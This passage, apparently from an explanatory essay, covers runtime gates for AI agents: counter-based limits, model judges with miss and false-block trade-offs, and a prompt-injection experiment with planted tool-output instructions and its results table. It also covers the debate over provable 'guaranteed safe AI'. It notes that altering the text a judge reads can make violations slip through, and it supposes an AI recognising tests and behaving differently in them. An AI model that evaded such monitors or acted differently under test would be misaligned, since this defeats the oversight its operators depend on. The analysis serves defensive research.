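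To enforce the transfer limit, the gate has to keep a running total for each recipient and day. If the limit is $1,000 and the assistant has already sent someone $800, the gate blocks a further $300. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Heck and colleagues, which applies only when the specification allows some risk.

A gate can't enforce a policy that isn't a safety property. Take the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation. Holding the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but a gate has to decide at once. MENTOR avoids this problem for tasks that end, because "don't finish before you have booked" is a safety property.

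Ray also considers whether a program can check the rules, for example to find a rule that forbids nothing. No program can do this for every set of rules if the rule language has two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. If counters only go up and rules compare each one with fixed numbers, a program can always do it, given enough time and memory. The daily limit and the withdrawal of access both fit this restricted language.

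### When a fallible model has to judge

The rule about emails is harder to check because it depends on whether the text contains personal information. In practice, another language model has to judge this, and it will sometimes be wrong. It gives each email a score, and the gate blocks emails that score above a threshold the developers choose. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless emails. For each rate of missed violations, the information available to the judge determines the lowest possible rate of false blocks. Ray shows that combining or wrapping judges can't improve on this limit unless it brings in new information.

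Small miss rates add up over a session. If a judge misses 5% of violations and the agent attempts 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming independent misses. Developers can keep that chance below 5% by reducing the miss rate to 0.05/20, or 0.25%, per attempt.

Developers can set the threshold using known violations, as long as those resemble the ones the agent will attempt. But with n examples, Ray's method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), so certifying 0.25% requires at least 399 examples. With too few examples, the method blocks everything. This happened with all 23 judges Ray tested at a target miss rate of 5%, because he had 35 violations and used half at a time, which can certify only about 5.3%. With a target of 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. Ray also found that altering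 the text a judge reads can make it miss more violations.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Suppose two agents behave identically without a gate, and the judge makes the same errors on both. After a block, one gives up and the other tries a different violation. Developers can't see this difference in records of ungated sessions, so they have to run the agent again with the gate in place.

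Ray did this with a small agent whose tools returned text containing instructions planted by an attacker. He ran 949 sessions with each gate and 949 without one:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls gated | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | – | 25% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 78% | 18% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12% | 24% |

The smaller judge stopped about nine in ten attacks, but a gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would also have stopped many of them. Another test suggests that judges of this size are poor at recognising attacks. Ray compared pairs of identical calls, one requested by the user and the other by untrusted text. A 3-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 7-billion-parameter model did so 97% of the time, yet the larger judge's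 gate made no statistically significant difference to attacks at the threshold he chose.

In a second comparison, on 389 tasks, the gates also caused some attacks to succeed. With the larger judge, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 succeeded only with it.

The same limits apply to MENTOR wherever the labeler has to interpret text. Agent-C and Soteria depend less on such interpretation because most of their rules concern recorded facts. A company that can express a rule through account numbers, amounts and database entries therefore gets a much stronger guarantee than one that has to rely on a model to interpret text.

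### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Ray sees recent guardrails for agents as examples of "guaranteed safe AI". David Dalrymple proposed this programme in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with co-authors including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team. The programme calls for a world model that describes how a system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may also bound the probability of a violation. The shield for the single-lane vehicle is a tiny example, and its world model includes gusts of wind.

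The strongest reason to want such proofs is that tests may fail for very capable systems. A system might recognise a test and behave differently in it, or act in ways its testers couldn't have imagined. A proof that covers every action the world model allows doesn't depend on the system's motives. People also don't have to prove anything about a huge network. They can require the AI to submit a plan or a controller along with a proof, and a small, trusted program can check the proof even if no human could have found it. The AI can also help write the world model and the specification, which people then review.

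Critics reply that the proof is easier than the modeling and specification it depends on. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that nobody can model or measure the world well enough for the dangers people worry about most. Proving that a molecule will harm no one, for instance, would require an accurate model of the human body. The specification is also hard to write, since "harm" has no agreed formal definition.

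Supporters can answer that a model doesn't have to be exact if it allows for the worst case. This works for the single-lane shield because the worst gust of wind is only slightly worse than an ordinary one. But the worst use somebody could make of a chemistry answer or a piece of software is vastly worse than the ordinary use, so a shield built for the worst case would block almost everything.

Developments since 2024 have weakened the objection that formal methods take too much expert labour. Formalising the rules took He and colleagues only a few hours for each set of tasks. When Kamath and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for retail tasks, a small agent had the same conformance and success rate as with handwritten rules. Language models now also write plans that a program verifier accepts, often after a few corrections.

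These successes come from settings where the critics' main objection hardly applies. An airline's booking system is a database, and its designers decided what each tool does to it, so an accurate world model is easy to obtain. The airline has also already written down what it forbids, though researchers still had to correct rules after seeing results. The programme is already practical for companies with procedures like these. Nobody has yet produced a world model and a specification that would make a proof of safety worth much for an assistant that gives open-ended advice or writes and runs its own software.
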